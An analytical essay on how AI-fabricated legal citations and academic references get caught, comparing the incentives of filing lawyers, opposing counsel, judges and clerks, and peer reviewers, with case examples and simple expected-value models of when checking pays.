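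The penalty was heavier in the Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the case with the unlicensed writers. Mike Singh Sethi and William Rounds blamed typing mistakes for their nonexistent cases and repeatedly denied that AI was responsible. The ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions* reports that the court found they had knowingly or recklessly made false statements at every later step, including in other cases. The court fined them $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months, according to Toohey's *Orange County immigration attorneys suspended for filing briefs filled with AI-hallucinated errors*.

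Some users delete fake cases but keep the legal claims that those cases supported. Lawyers did this to a brief in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case. This makes the brief harder to check, because a reader now has no citation to look up. Williams made a related argument in *Withers*, pointing out that her statements of the law were correct even though the cases were fake. Aycock gave her no credit for this and quoted an earlier judge who had called such a match "a stroke of pure luck".

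Other users say nothing, like the Colorado lawyer in *People v. Crabill*, who found the problem before the hearing. Suppose that disclosing a fabrication always brings a penalty *d*, while hiding it brings a larger penalty *c*, but only if someone else catches it, which happens with probability *p*. Hiding then brings a smaller penalty on average whenever *p* × *c* is less than *d*, which gives lawyers an incentive to stay silent. If other people catch 65% of filed fabrications, the penalty for hiding one has to be about one and a half times the penalty for disclosing it to remove that incentive. If they catch only 20%, it has to be five times as large. Some lawyers will disclose regardless because it is right, but for the rest, honesty depends partly on whether opponents and judges are checking.

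### The case for relying on users

Successful self-checks leave no trace in the record, so these cases cannot show that users are generally careless. There is also a good argument for putting the duty to check on the user, even if many users fail at it. The user chose the tool, benefits from the time saved, and can check each citation once, before anyone has relied on it. If the user doesn't, the opponent and the judge may each have to do so. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit considered requiring everyone who files a brief to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its text. Many commenters thought this unnecessary because lawyers already had to file accurate briefs, and the court dropped the idea. It later cited those existing duties when it fined Hersh.

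In the Jackson Hospital case, the lender asked for $35,227.20 in legal fees and the hospital for $20,494, mostly for answering Preston's filings and seeking sanctions over them. Gordon Rees paid both amounts in full. Preston could have avoided the expense by looking up her citations in Westlaw, as she normally did.

Making the user pay should encourage checking, but it does not always work. In March 2026, two months after apologising to Aycock in person, Wilson filed two documents containing nonexistent cases and statutes in a Louisiana bankruptcy court. One repeat offender does not show that deterrence fails, but the threat depends on someone else checking the citations. Gordon Rees paid those fees because a judge had grown suspicious and two opponents, who stood to lose money if Preston's motion succeeded, had read her citations closely.

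## Opponents in litigation

An opponent has to answer a brief, and often can't do that without looking up the cases it cites. Lawyers who subscribe to Westlaw or Lexis can search far more than a free database holds. Unlike the AI user, an opponent hopes the search will fail, because a missing case weakens the argument it was meant to support and makes the judge distrust the rest of the brief. The court may also order the other side to pay for the time the opponent spent on the missing case.

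### *Mata v. Avianca*

The first well-known catch came from lawyers for the airline Avianca. Roberto Mata had sued Avianca, saying a serving cart injured his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the suit because he had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on claims against international airlines. Mata's lawyers replied on 1 March, citing decisions that appeared to show a bankruptcy could pause the deadline. Steven Schwartz had written the reply using ChatGPT, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it after reading it for style.

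As Judge P. Kevin Castel recounts in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, Avianca's lawyers answered on 15 March that they could not find most of the cases, and that the few they had found did not support Mata's points. They listed seven missing decisions by name and citation. Charlotin's database does not show who noticed first, but Castel's chronology shows that Avianca's lawyers did, because the judge made his own search only after their answer. They had little choice but to look up the cases, because their motion might fail if bankruptcy had paused the deadline.

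Opposing counsel noticed the problem within two weeks, but confirming that cases were fabricated took much longer. Schwartz had searched for one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and couldn't find it, but he assumed that ChatGPT had access to something he lacked. In April, Judge Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions. The plaintiff's lawyers filed copies or excerpts of eight, several of which were also fabricated. The text of *Varghese* gave inconsistent accounts of who was suing and why, and it cited other cases that did not exist. The clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided *Varghese* confirmed that the ruling was not real.

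Mata's lawyers began to admit the truth on 25 May, ten weeks after Avianca challenged the cases they had cited. Judge Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, payable to the court. He wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had come clean soon after that challenge.

### Fabrications that continued after notice

In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd. v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a trademark case in the same court, Judge Katherine Polk Failla explains that Joel MacMull, the lawyer who found the errors in Affable's brief, represented a co-defendant, Top Experience. Other accounts often credit an opponent. NYSBA, for example, credits "opposing counsel". Top Experience and Affable had both asked the court on 20 June 2025 to dismiss the same complaint, so MacMull did not have to answer Affable's brief. He may have worried that it would discredit Top's own motion.

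Two days later MacMull emailed Affable's lawyer, Steven Feldman, a list of the false citations. He asked Feldman to withdraw the brief and explain why to the court, and warned that he would otherwise have to report the problem himself. Feldman blamed the loss of a database subscription and asked MacMull to check a corrected draft, but MacMull refused. Feldman then falsely claimed that he had already told the court. On 26 June MacMull wrote to the judge, identifying at least 13 nonexistent cases and eight real ones with invented quotations.

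Feldman kept filing false citations. In his formal explanation to Failla, he compared himself to the scribes of an ancient Assyrian library and attributed a quotation to *Mata* that does not appear in the decision. Failla searched Google and found the words in an article about the case. In August, Feldman submitted a new brief citing a nonexistent decision called *Himmelstein*, which MacMull caught. Both sides had already cited a real *Himmelstein* decision on the point in their papers.

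In February 2026 Failla struck Affable's filings and entered a default judgment against it, so the plaintiffs won their claims against Affable without having to prove them. They gained the most, although they had not caught the fabrications. Accounts differ on who could apply for legal fees. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street* (Barago, 2026) reports that Failla allowed Top's lawyers to apply, while NYSBA mentions only the plaintiffs' lawyers.

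### Who noticed first

News reports can also credit the wrong person for catching a fabrication. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a family claimed that a hoverboard had caught fire and burned down their house. On 22 January 2025, their lawyers filed motions to exclude evidence, citing nine cases, eight of which did not exist. 404 Media's *Lawyers Caught Citing AI-Hallucinated Cases Call It a 'Cautionary Tale'* opened with a judge calling out the law firm and did not mention the defendants' part.

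The defendants were the first to notice the fabricated cases. The U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming's *Wadsworth v. Walmart Inc* (2025) records that they raised the likely use of AI in their response on 29 January, eight days before the judge ordered the family's lawyers to explain themselves. Mealey's *Hoverboard Fire Defendants* (2025) reported the accusation by 3 February. According to Law360's *Injury Attys Admit 'Embarrassment' Of AI-Hallucinated Cites*, the defendants told the court that all but one of the cases seemed to exist only "in the world of artificial intelligence".

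Rudwin Ayala, who had drafted the motions, said he learned of the problem only from the judge's order. He and his colleagues withdrew the motions within a day, admitted what had happened and paid the defendants' fees for answering them. An opponent's accusation may be easier to overlook or dismiss as a tactic than a judge's order. The defendants blamed ChatGPT and gave the court a screenshot in which it identified one of the fake cases, but Ayala had used his firm's own AI platform. The judge pointed out that ChatGPT might have been repeating what the defendants had typed into it.

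Nobody has published a count of who raised the problem across a representative set of cases. Barago's examples can't provide one, because she chose them to contrast lawyers who caught errors with lawyers who missed them. A less biased sample is the six cases of lawyers misusing AI that NYSBA describes in the main text, not the endnotes, of its June 2026 article.

| Who raised the problem | Cases | Number |
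|---|---|---|
| Opponent | *LeTennier*, *Cassata*, *Zareh* | 3 |
| Co-defendant | *Flycatcher* | 1 |
| Probably the court, since the opponent did not | *Billups* | 1 |
| Unclear | *Idehen* | 1 |

The table shows little more than that catches by opponents are not rare. The NYSBA article presents cases chosen as emblematic. Even in a random sample, three such catches out of six would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 88%.

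### What opponents gain from a catch

Opponents now ask for their fees, and courts have awarded some large sums. Bloomberg Government reports that an Illinois law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm, which had discovered fake citations in a filing. The largest award NYSBA knew of in June 2026 was about $95,000, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, for the defendants' costs of dealing with the plaintiffs' tainted briefs. Smaller awards include the $8,000 a New York firm had to pay in *Cassata*.

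Most of these payments cover work an opponent does after finding a fabrication. In *Williams v. Honl*, according to Barago, the Oregon Court of Appeals awarded just over $8,000 for responding to the bad brief and to the court's order about it. In *Support Community v. MPH International*, a California federal court awarded fees for work on the citation errors only if it was done after the plaintiff had filed its main response. An Arizona court in *Montes v. Suns Legacy Partners* also covered the time spent identifying the fabrications. But no court pays an opponent for checking citations that turn out to be real, so while fee awards make it cheaper to report a fabrication, they probably do less to persuade anyone to look for one.

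An opponent can gain more when exposing fabrications weakens the other side's argument. In *Support Community*, the judge let the defendant refile its motion without the fabricated cases but did not let it replace them with real ones, which left its argument with less support.

To recover fees, the opponent also has to have spent time dealing with the fabrications. In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, two defendants pointed out nonexistent cases in the plaintiff's filings. A third defendant had received a filing with the same kind of problem but did not mention it in reply. This defendant asked for fees once the court was considering sanctions. The court refused because it found no evidence that this defendant's lawyers had spent any particular time on the fabrications.

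### When checking pays

Suppose that checking a citation costs *C*, that the check has a probability *p* of exposing a fabrication, and that exposing one is worth *V* to the opponent. An opponent who cares only about the result of the case will check when

*p* × *V* > *C*.

Equivalently, they check when *p* is greater than *C* / *V*. *V* includes the better chance of winning, any fees the court awards and the damage to the other side's credibility, minus the cost of reporting the problem.

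Suppose, using invented numbers, that the opponent's lawyer charges $400 an hour and that each citation in the brief has a 1% chance of being fabricated. The brief cites *Harlow* on its central point and twenty other cases on side points, such as the familiar rule that judges should read complaints generously.

Showing that *Harlow* is fabricated would probably win the motion, which is worth $50,000 to the client, so checking it has an expected value of $500. Finding and reading it takes half an hour and costs $200, so the lawyer checks. The lawyer would probably have read it anyway to answer the argument, in which case the check costs nothing extra.

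Looking up a citation on a side point takes six minutes and costs $40. Nobody disputes the rule it supports, so exposing a fabrication would only embarrass the other side, which is worth, say, $2,000. The expected value of checking is $20, less than the cost, so the lawyer doesn't look it up. Checking would be worthwhile only if the lawyer thought the chance of a fabrication was above 2%, compared with 0.4% for *Harlow*.

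Two things can change that decision. One is finding a first fabrication. If *Harlow* turns out to be fake, the lawyer might reasonably estimate a 25% chance that each of the other citations is fake too. Even if each further fabrication is worth only $500, checking a citation is then worth $125, about three times what it costs. This may partly explain why lawyers who catch one false citation often produce a long list, as MacMull did.

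The other is a tool that checks the whole brief at once. The chance that at least one of the twenty side citations is fabricated is 18%, so checking all of them is worth about $364. Looking them up one by one would cost $800. If running the tool and reading its report takes fifteen minutes ($100), and it wrongly flags three real cases that take six minutes each to clear ($120), the total is $220, which is less than the check is worth. With ten false alarms, the total rises to $500, and the check is no longer worthwhile. A tool's precision therefore affects whether opponents use it.

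The inequality also implies that as AI models improve, there will be fewer fabrications, but opponents will be less likely to check the ones that remain. If the chance of a fabrication in each citation falls from 1% to 0.1%, looking up *Harlow* is worth only $50, and opponents have little reason to open anything they weren't already going to read.

This calculation describes the reasons lawyers give, though they don't actually do it, and some check out of habit or professional duty. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Obligation to Cite-Check the Cases Cited by the Other Side*, the law professor Eugene Volokh writes that lawyers have little reason to track down citations on tangential, uncontroversial points. He adds that even a bulk tool costs the client money, since someone has to examine each supposed error, rule out a typo and write it up.

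### Opponents who noticed nothing

*Dec v. Mullin*, a March 2026 Seventh Circuit decision on an immigration appeal, is the clearest example of opposing counsel missing fabricated citations on a side point. Danuta Dec's opening brief cited two nonexistent cases and an invented quotation, mostly to support the standard of review, which is how closely an appeals court examines the decision below. Both sides agreed on the standard, so the government's lawyers would have gained little by looking up the cases. The court publicly admonished Dec's lawyer and added that the failure of opposing counsel to catch the errors "also gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree". Dec's lawyer denied using AI and thought she had copied the passage from an older brief, an explanation the judges found plausible. If she was right, the readers of that brief may have missed the fabrications too.

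*Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 California appeal, is harder to explain this way. Sylvia Noland had lost a claim for pay and commission against the owners of two Los Angeles properties. Her lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, used several chatbots on her appeal briefs and did not read the cases they cited. Of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief, 21 were fabricated. Most were attributed to real cases, as in *Fletcher*.

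But these quotations concerned central issues. Noland's main argument was that the trial judge should not have considered a second motion for summary judgment, which is a request to decide a case without a trial. The brief quoted *Schimmel v. Levin* as condemning such repeat motions, but the real decision never mentions summary judgment. Mostafavi also cited an apparently nonexistent case to argue that the owners' lawyer, Michael Yadegari, deserved sanctions for making false statements about a road accident, so Yadegari had a strong personal reason to check that citation.

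Yet the California Court of Appeal's *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025) found that the owners' side seemed to have learned of the problem only from the court's order. The owners had asked for all their legal fees from the appeal, but the judges refused because the owners had neither alerted them to the fabrications nor documented the fees. Mostafavi's $10,000 penalty went to the court. The owners may have missed the fabrications because they could win the appeal without reading the cases Noland cited. A 2005 California Supreme Court decision had already settled the main issue in their favour.

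In *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minnesota case from November 2025, the opposing lawyer admitted that he had not reviewed any of the cases the other side had cited. Judge Laurie Miller discovered that some did not exist when she looked up the key authorities herself after the hearing. According to the extract in The Volokh Conspiracy, she found his failure to check troubling but not punishable, since he had not cited any fake cases to her. She objected to leaving the court as "the last line of defense" and said she could have dealt with the problem at the hearing if he had raised it.

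In *Landberg v. City of New York*, the lawyers for both defendants missed faulty citations in the plaintiff's appeal brief. The plaintiff had tripped on a loose brick and sued the city and the neighbouring landowner. UIC Law Library reports that her lawyer's brief cited at least three apparently fictitious cases and misrepresented the law in ten others. The landowner's lawyer told the judges that he had not noticed that a legal principle in the brief was wrong. The city's lawyer had read the brief but concentrated on her own issue, whether the city had received prior written notice of the defect. Each defendant had a reason to study only part of the brief, so both lawyers could overlook a passage that mattered less to their clients.

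In its June 2026 decision, quoted by Minnesota Lawyer (2026), the appeals court described invented quotations from New York's highest court that were "wholly contrary to actual law". It ordered the plaintiff's lawyer to pay $8,000 and his firm $2,500, both to a state fund that protects lawyers' clients. Flanagan (2026) notes in *Courts in New York Continue to Crack Down on Attorneys’ Faulty Reliance* that the court dealt with the injury claim in a relatively short decision and spent far more time on the brief.

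The opponents in *Noland*, *Dec* and *Landberg* all won their appeals. Their wins fit the inequality, because a lawyer who expects to win anyway gains little from discrediting the other side. This is weak evidence, since appeals courts uphold most of the decisions they review. The opponents' failures are also public only because judges found the fabrications they had missed.

### Whether opponents should have to check

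Judges have begun to write as though lawyers must check the other side's citations. Miller told lawyers in *Nuvola* that their obligations include "a basic cite-check of the cases cited by the other side". In *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*, Judge Aycock, who also presided over *Withers*, told all parties to be diligent in flagging AI misuse, quoting the warning in *Elizondo* that errors might otherwise go undetected and lead to an outcome the law does not support.

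April Dawson, an associate dean at North Carolina Central University School of Law, supports this trend. In ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps*, she argues that lawyers already owe their clients zealous advocacy, which includes carefully reading the cases their opponents rely on. A lawyer who did that would find any that don't exist.

The argument is strong for citations like those in *Noland*, which were used to argue the main issue of the appeal. It is weaker for *Dec*, where a client might reasonably object to paying for research on a rule that nobody disputed. One of the *Landberg* judges gave a reason that applies to both cases: lawyers are officers of the court and owe it their help as well as serving their clients. A court benefits from learning that a citation on a side point is fake, because it might otherwise cite the case in its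 decision. But in the example above, the opponent would pay the $40 to look it up and the court would get most of the benefit.

Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, thinks it would be unfair to go as far as punishing lawyers whose own filings are accurate, and told the ABA Journal that doing so would be "somewhat of a slippery slope." Rule 11 covers what a lawyer signs, and the ethics rule on honesty towards courts covers false statements that a lawyer makes and evidence the lawyer knows to be false. Neither rule mentions failing to catch someone else's errors. Hoffee and Berman, in *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations*, think the remark about opposing counsel in *Dec* may not be binding, and that Rule 11 would not seem to support sanctions unless the opponent had repeated the fake cases in a signed response.

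Lawyers have a duty to report serious misconduct by other lawyers once they know about it, but UIC Law Library notes that they have no general duty to investigate an opponent's filings. The reporting duty therefore gives them no reason to look for fabrications. It may even slightly discourage looking, since a lawyer who finds a fabrication then has to decide whether to report a colleague.

Volokh at first thought that lawyers did not need to check every citation in their opponents' briefs. He now advises lawyers who have Westlaw to run its document checker on those briefs, because judges are clearly annoyed when lawyers miss fabrications. He has not withdrawn his point about cost, and he doubts that courts will sanction anyone for missing them. Wilkinson gives similar practical advice. He accepts that checking only the citations that look odd is no longer enough, and he thinks the issue is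 whether judges see a lawyer as competent.

The burden would fall unevenly, because a large firm can run a brief through a commercial checker in minutes, while a sole practitioner may not have one. Aycock's instruction and the one in *Elizondo* apply to "all parties", which taken literally includes self-represented litigants. They often lack access to the commercial databases, yet they would have to verify the citations of law firms with far more resources.

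So far, courts have mostly withheld benefits from opponents who miss fabrications rather than fining them. The owners in *Noland* lost their chance to recover fees, and in *Torres Campos v. Munoz* a man could not challenge a ruling based on fake cases because his own lawyer had put them in the draft order. This approach gives lawyers more reason to check citations without making every client pay for it, and it addresses Wilkinson's worry about punishing lawyers whose filings are accurate. It has less effect on a lawyer who expects to win and doesn't plan to seek fees. That lawyer's strongest reason to check a citation on a side point may be to avoid having to explain the omission to an irritated judge.

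## Judges and their clerks

Judges and their clerks look up cited cases because they need authorities for their own written decision. Unlike an opponent, a judge gains nothing when a case can't be found, and usually gets extra work. A clerk, often a recent law graduate, researches the disputed points and may write the first draft. In 2025, two federal judges, Julien Neals of New Jersey and Henry Wingate of Mississippi, wrote letters about orders they had withdrawn because of AI errors. Both said that every draft opinion normally goes through several levels of review, including citation-checking software, and that clerks verify the software's results (Neals, 2025; Wingate, 2025).

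These checks protect the court's decision, but they don't cover everything in the parties' briefs. If a judge plans to rely on *Harlow*, a clerk will try to open it. If the judge is going to rule against the side that cited *Harlow*, or can decide the motion on another point, nobody at the court may need to read it. Looking up every citation would take too long. At six minutes each, a clerk would need four hours to check two briefs with twenty citations each for a single motion.

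### When nobody else is checking

The court may be the only one checking for fabrications if the other side has no lawyer, doesn't respond, or gets no chance to respond. In *Ko v. Li*, a family and estate dispute in Toronto, all three respondents appeared without lawyers. Hanna Ko wanted the court to set aside her divorce from a man who had since died, and to remove one of the trustees of his estate. Her lawyer, Jisuh Lee, relied on two cases at the hearing. Lee's factum, or written argument, linked to both on CanLII, a free database of Canadian law. One link led Justice Myers to a dispute about commercial real estate, and the other to an error page (Myers, 2025).

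Myers searched CanLII for both cases and found neither, and Lee couldn't give him copies. After the hearing he went through the factum again and couldn't locate a third case it cited. He also opened a real case, *Johnson v. Lanka*, which Lee had cited as an example of a court removing trustees, and found that the court had refused to remove them. Myers searched two commercial databases and Google before he ordered Lee to explain why he should not hold her in contempt.

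Anyone could have clicked those links, but Myers mentions no objection from the respondents, one of whom supported Ko's account. Ko still won her main point despite the false citations. Myers set aside the divorce because the application had left out a 15-year-old child of the marriage, and because nobody could contradict Ko's evidence that her husband had threatened her into signing. Lee at first told the court that a student had prepared the factum. *The Saga of Ko v. Li* (Kosa and Maitman-Markowski, 2025) reports that she admitted in September that she had prepared it alone, and that the court referred her to the Attorney General.

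In *Lacey v. State Farm*, both sides had lawyers, but they filed their briefs at the same time, so State Farm could not respond to the plaintiff's citations in its brief. Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge appointed as special master to manage part of the case, had to decide whether the insurer could keep certain documents confidential. In his 2025 order for the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, Wilner writes that the plaintiff's authorities persuaded, or at least intrigued, him, so he looked them up on Westlaw and found that some did not exist. One long quotation that strongly supported the plaintiff did not appear in the decision cited for it. Wilner called the experience "scary" because he had nearly put the false material into an order.

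Wilner emailed the plaintiff's lawyers about two authorities he couldn't confirm, and later that day the firm K&L Gates sent a new version without them. An associate thanked him for catching the two errors and told him that the citations were now up to date, but about six AI errors remained. Wilner learned how the brief was written only after he demanded a fuller explanation. A lawyer at a second firm had used AI to write an outline, K&L Gates had built the brief on it without knowing that, and nobody at either firm had checked the citations. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way.

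If nine of a brief's 27 citations are wrong, a reader who opens five at random has an 89% chance of picking at least one of the nine, although they still have to recognise the error. If only one of the same 27 is wrong, the chance is 19%. Courts that check a handful of citations will therefore catch users who leave many errors much more often than users who leave one.

Many of the known briefs contain a lot of errors. Cronkite News reports that in *Mavy v. Commissioner of Social Security*, an Arizona disability case, the judge found problems with 12 of the 19 cited cases. Known briefs may have many errors because people who don't check their citations tend to leave several, but briefs with a single fabrication could also be common and mostly escape notice.

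The lawyer's brief in *Mavy* attributed three of its invented cases to real judges of the federal court in Arizona, which was also hearing the appeal. Any of the three judges could have noticed that they had never written the decision attributed to them. The judge hearing the appeal ordered the lawyer to write to each of them and explain.

Judges also have to check quotations from real cases, which takes more than following a link. In *Kapahi Real Estate Inc. v. Elite Real Estate Club of Toronto Inc*, Myers (2026) describes a factum that correctly cited real cases but contained invented quotations from them, and suggests that this might be the next generation of AI hallucinations. US lawyers had already filed similar briefs, including those in *Noland* and *Fletcher*. The method that worked in *Ko* would not have exposed the invented quotations.

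### Orders that lawyers write for the court

A court's review of its own drafts doesn't help much when lawyers write the orders. Judges in many state courts commonly rely on lawyers to do this, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). A busy judge may check that the draft matches the ruling without looking up the cases the draft cites.

A Georgia divorce ruling cited two nonexistent cases. Sufyan Esaam had divorced Nimat Shahid after giving notice by publication, which courts allow when a spouse can't be found. Shahid had moved to Texas, and in October 2023 she asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that Esaam had not made a proper effort to find her. *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025) explains that Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch, cited the two cases in her response. Lynch also seems to have prepared the order rejecting Shahid's request, which cited the same cases.

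Shahid pointed out the fake cases when she asked the Georgia Court of Appeals to review the order. Lynch ignored the point in her brief. Of the brief's 15 citations, 11 were either apparently fictitious or irrelevant, including one she used to ask for legal fees. In June 2025 the appeals court fined Lynch $2,500, the most it could, and sent the case back for a new hearing, which put Shahid back where she had started 20 months earlier.

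The fake cases helped her in one respect. She had not supplied a transcript of the original hearing, and without one an appeals court normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law. The court held that an order citing two nonexistent cases overcame that presumption.

*Torres Campos v. Munoz* was a dispute over a dog, Kyra, which Leslie Munoz did not want to share with her former partner. The appeals court's opinion, reprinted in the State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?*, traces one of the false cases to a blogger's article on Reddit, which a friend sent to Munoz. The article described *Marriage of Twigg*, a nonexistent California Supreme Court decision about the emotional well-being of people in custody disputes.

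Munoz's cousin, the lawyer Roxanne Chung Bonar, represented her for free. Bonar cited *Twigg* and a second false case, *Teegarden*, in a letter to Torres's lawyer, and Munoz cited *Twigg* in a statement to the court. Torres's side replied without questioning the citation. In September 2024 the court ruled against Torres and told his lawyer to draft the order. Her draft included both cases, and the court approved it.

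About a year passed before Torres's side told a court that the cases were invented. By then the appeals court had dismissed his appeal because he had not filed an opening brief, and had refused once to reinstate it. Bonar insisted that *Twigg* was real and supplied a decision date and two more citations, all false. When the court asked for a copy, she admitted the case did not exist. She said she had assumed the trial court had already checked the citations in its record.

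In *Citation Laundering* (2026), James Mixon, a managing attorney at the California Court of Appeal, uses the title phrase for what happened to *Twigg*. A fake case becomes more credible as genuine legal documents repeat it.

In March 2026 the appeals court agreed that the trial court had wrongly relied on fictional cases, but held that Torres had lost the right to object. His other argument, for a new legal test in pet custody cases, failed because he had no transcript of the hearing. The order stood, so he got no time with Kyra. Bonar had to pay $5,000.

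Under California's standards for courts, a judge who uses generative AI should take reasonable steps to verify its output. The judges also noticed that this standard does not appear to cover AI errors in orders that lawyers draft. The court recommended guidelines or rules on verifying citations, particularly in those orders.

A prosecutor's draft caused similar trouble in a murder case. Hannah Payne, who was serving life plus 13 years, had asked a Georgia court for a new trial. The prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, opposed her with a brief that cited nonexistent cases, then wrote most of the order denying the request, according to *Payne v. State* (Land, 2026). The Georgia Supreme Court raised the false citations at oral argument in March 2026. Leslie admitted using AI for the order and later briefs, and the court suspended her, according to ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme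 court for artificial intelligence use*.

In *Shahid*, *Torres Campos* and *Payne*, the false cases came from the side that won in the trial court. A fabrication does the most damage in a winning brief, because the court is likely to adopt the brief's reasoning and may adopt its citations too. The loser has a strong reason to read the court's order closely, but by then needs an appeal to change it.

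A published decision can even put a false case into the databases that people use to check cases. UNC Law Library reports that after *Mata v. Avianca*, Westlaw and Lexis both added the full text of the invented *Varghese* decision, with links from it to other fake cases. Within a few days both services had removed the text and added disclaimers, keeping *Varghese* only as an image inside the real opinion.

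### When the court's own staff use AI

Neals and Wingate wrote their letters because Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, had asked whether AI was behind their withdrawn orders. In Neals's court, a law school intern had used ChatGPT without permission, and without telling anyone, to research an opinion in a securities case against the drug company CorMedix. On 30 June 2025 the court issued an early draft by mistake, without the usual review and citation check. The draft contained invented quotations such as "classic evidence of scienter" (intent to deceive), which Techdirt's *Judge Pulls Opinion Full Of AI-Style Hallucinations* (2025) describes as the kind of plausible legal language that chatbots produce. Defence lawyers reported the errors in a letter more than three weeks later, on 22 July.

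Wingate's order temporarily restrained the defendants in a suit that a teachers' union had brought against Mississippi officials. One of his law clerks had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft it. Again, the court issued an early draft before it had gone through final review. The defendants asked Wingate to clarify or correct the order, and he replaced it on 23 July, three days after issuing it.

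According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, the orders contained errors beyond case law. They misquoted state law, referred to people who had no part in the case and attributed fake quotations to defendants, who could spot those quotations without using Westlaw.

Both judges blamed a skipped step, which is plausible but hard to verify, since the only detailed accounts are their own. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft, and staff attach Westlaw printouts of all cited cases. The printouts should catch nonexistent cases, because there would be nothing to print. Neals had banned AI research only by word of mouth, and has now put the ban in writing.

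It isn't clear how often court staff make such errors. The office that administers the federal courts keeps no statistics on judges who withdraw opinions for this reason, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). In late 2025, Cronkite News found that Charlotin's database attributed the false material to judges in two of its 324 US cases and to lawyers in 128. The true number for judges could be much higher, because a party that benefits from an order has little reason to question it, and lawyers may hesitate to accuse the judge who will decide the rest of their case.

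A single error in a judge's opinion can also do more harm than one in a lawyer's brief. Schlegel points out in *Judges Using AI Wrongly Is Not Just a Problem* that the damage from a lawyer's misuse of AI usually ends with the case, while other people may cite a judge's opinion for years. Neals and Wingate both removed their flawed orders from public view partly for this reason, and both mentioned self-represented litigants among those who might rely on the orders.

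### The burden on courts

Judges complain that fabrications take time away from the cases they are supposed to decide. Bloomberg Government quotes Judge Marina Garcia Marmolejo, who sanctioned a Texas lawyer for a brief in which the only real case was one opposing counsel had supplied. She wrote that her court, one of the busiest in the country, had "scant resources to spare" for finding such errors. Lee Dunst, a magistrate judge in New York, found five nonexistent cases in a routine procedural motion and then had to research how other courts punish lawyers for misusing AI.

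In *Nuvola*, Judge Miller wanted opponents to catch fake cases before the court had to. The adversarial process can expose fabrications, and it did so quickly after Wingate's order. But it needs an opponent who has the means to check, a chance to respond and a reason to care about the point. The respondents in *Ko* lacked the means to check, and State Farm had no chance to respond. Torres had all three, but his side still missed both cases until it was too late.

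Even when an opponent catches a fabrication, the court still has to deal with it. Judges don't bill the parties for their time, but special masters charge fees, so *Lacey* offers a rare estimate of what this work costs. Wilner put the cost at about $26,100 for work on the different versions of the brief, his orders, the hearing and the sanctions decision. A private special master may cost more than a judge's time would, but the figure is still far above the $1,500 to $5,000 that Dunst had written only weeks earlier sanctions tended to range between.

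Looking up the false cases on Westlaw probably accounted for little of the $26,100. Most of the work came afterwards, when Wilner had to establish what had happened, hear from the lawyers and decide on a penalty. He would have had to do much of that even if State Farm had found the errors first. He made the plaintiff's two law firms pay the full amount, plus $5,000 towards State Farm's legal fees. He also denied the plaintiff all the documents she had asked for, although he accepted that she was not to blame.

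## Peer reviewers, moderators and editors before publication

A judge who accepts an argument usually has to cite the case behind it, so someone at the court will try to open that case. A peer reviewer, however, can recommend a paper without relying on any of its references. Reviewers are mostly unpaid researchers from the same field, who judge whether the method is sound, the result is new and the evidence supports the conclusions. If they read the references at all, they are often looking for omissions. Moderators at preprint sites check more quickly for unsuitable manuscripts. News editors decide whether a story is worth running, and many trust the writer to have spoken to the people quoted.

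### Why reviewers rarely open references

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (*GhostCite*, 2026) surveyed 94 researchers about how they handle citations. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 23 did not check references thoroughly and 24 had never suspected a fake one. Asked who is mainly responsible for accurate citations, 91.5% of all respondents named authors and 3.2% named reviewers. When it came to suspicious references, 44.4% said they would keep the problem to themselves, either checking privately or ignoring it. The sample of reviewers is small, and Xu and colleagues suspect that respondents exaggerated how careful they were.

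Checking every reference would take reviewers a lot of time. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) studied computational linguistics conferences, where a typical paper has 39 references and reviewers in one 2025 round had an average of 3.9 papers each. At six minutes a reference, the figure used above for court citations, a reviewer would need about 15 hours to look them all up. Reviewers in this field also have only a few weeks, and the organisers can reject a late reviewer's own submissions.

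Confirming that a reference is false can take even longer. Xu and colleagues needed 16 people and about a month to check 2,530 references that their software had flagged. According to ThePrint's *1 in every 277 biomedical papers worldwide has a fake citation* (2026), Maxim Topaz, a Columbia University researcher who led one of the largest audits of false references, thinks it is unreasonable to expect reviewers to verify every reference. A reviewer also gains nothing by finding a fabrication, whereas an opponent in a lawsuit who finds one may win the motion.

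### False references that passed review

The best-known examples come from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. GPTZero, a company that makes AI detection software, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025, and its staff checked whatever the software flagged. They found 100 false citations in 53 papers, about 1% of those scanned. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, points out that three to five expert reviewers had read each paper. *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) quotes a statement from the NeurIPS board that it had told reviewers to flag hallucinations.

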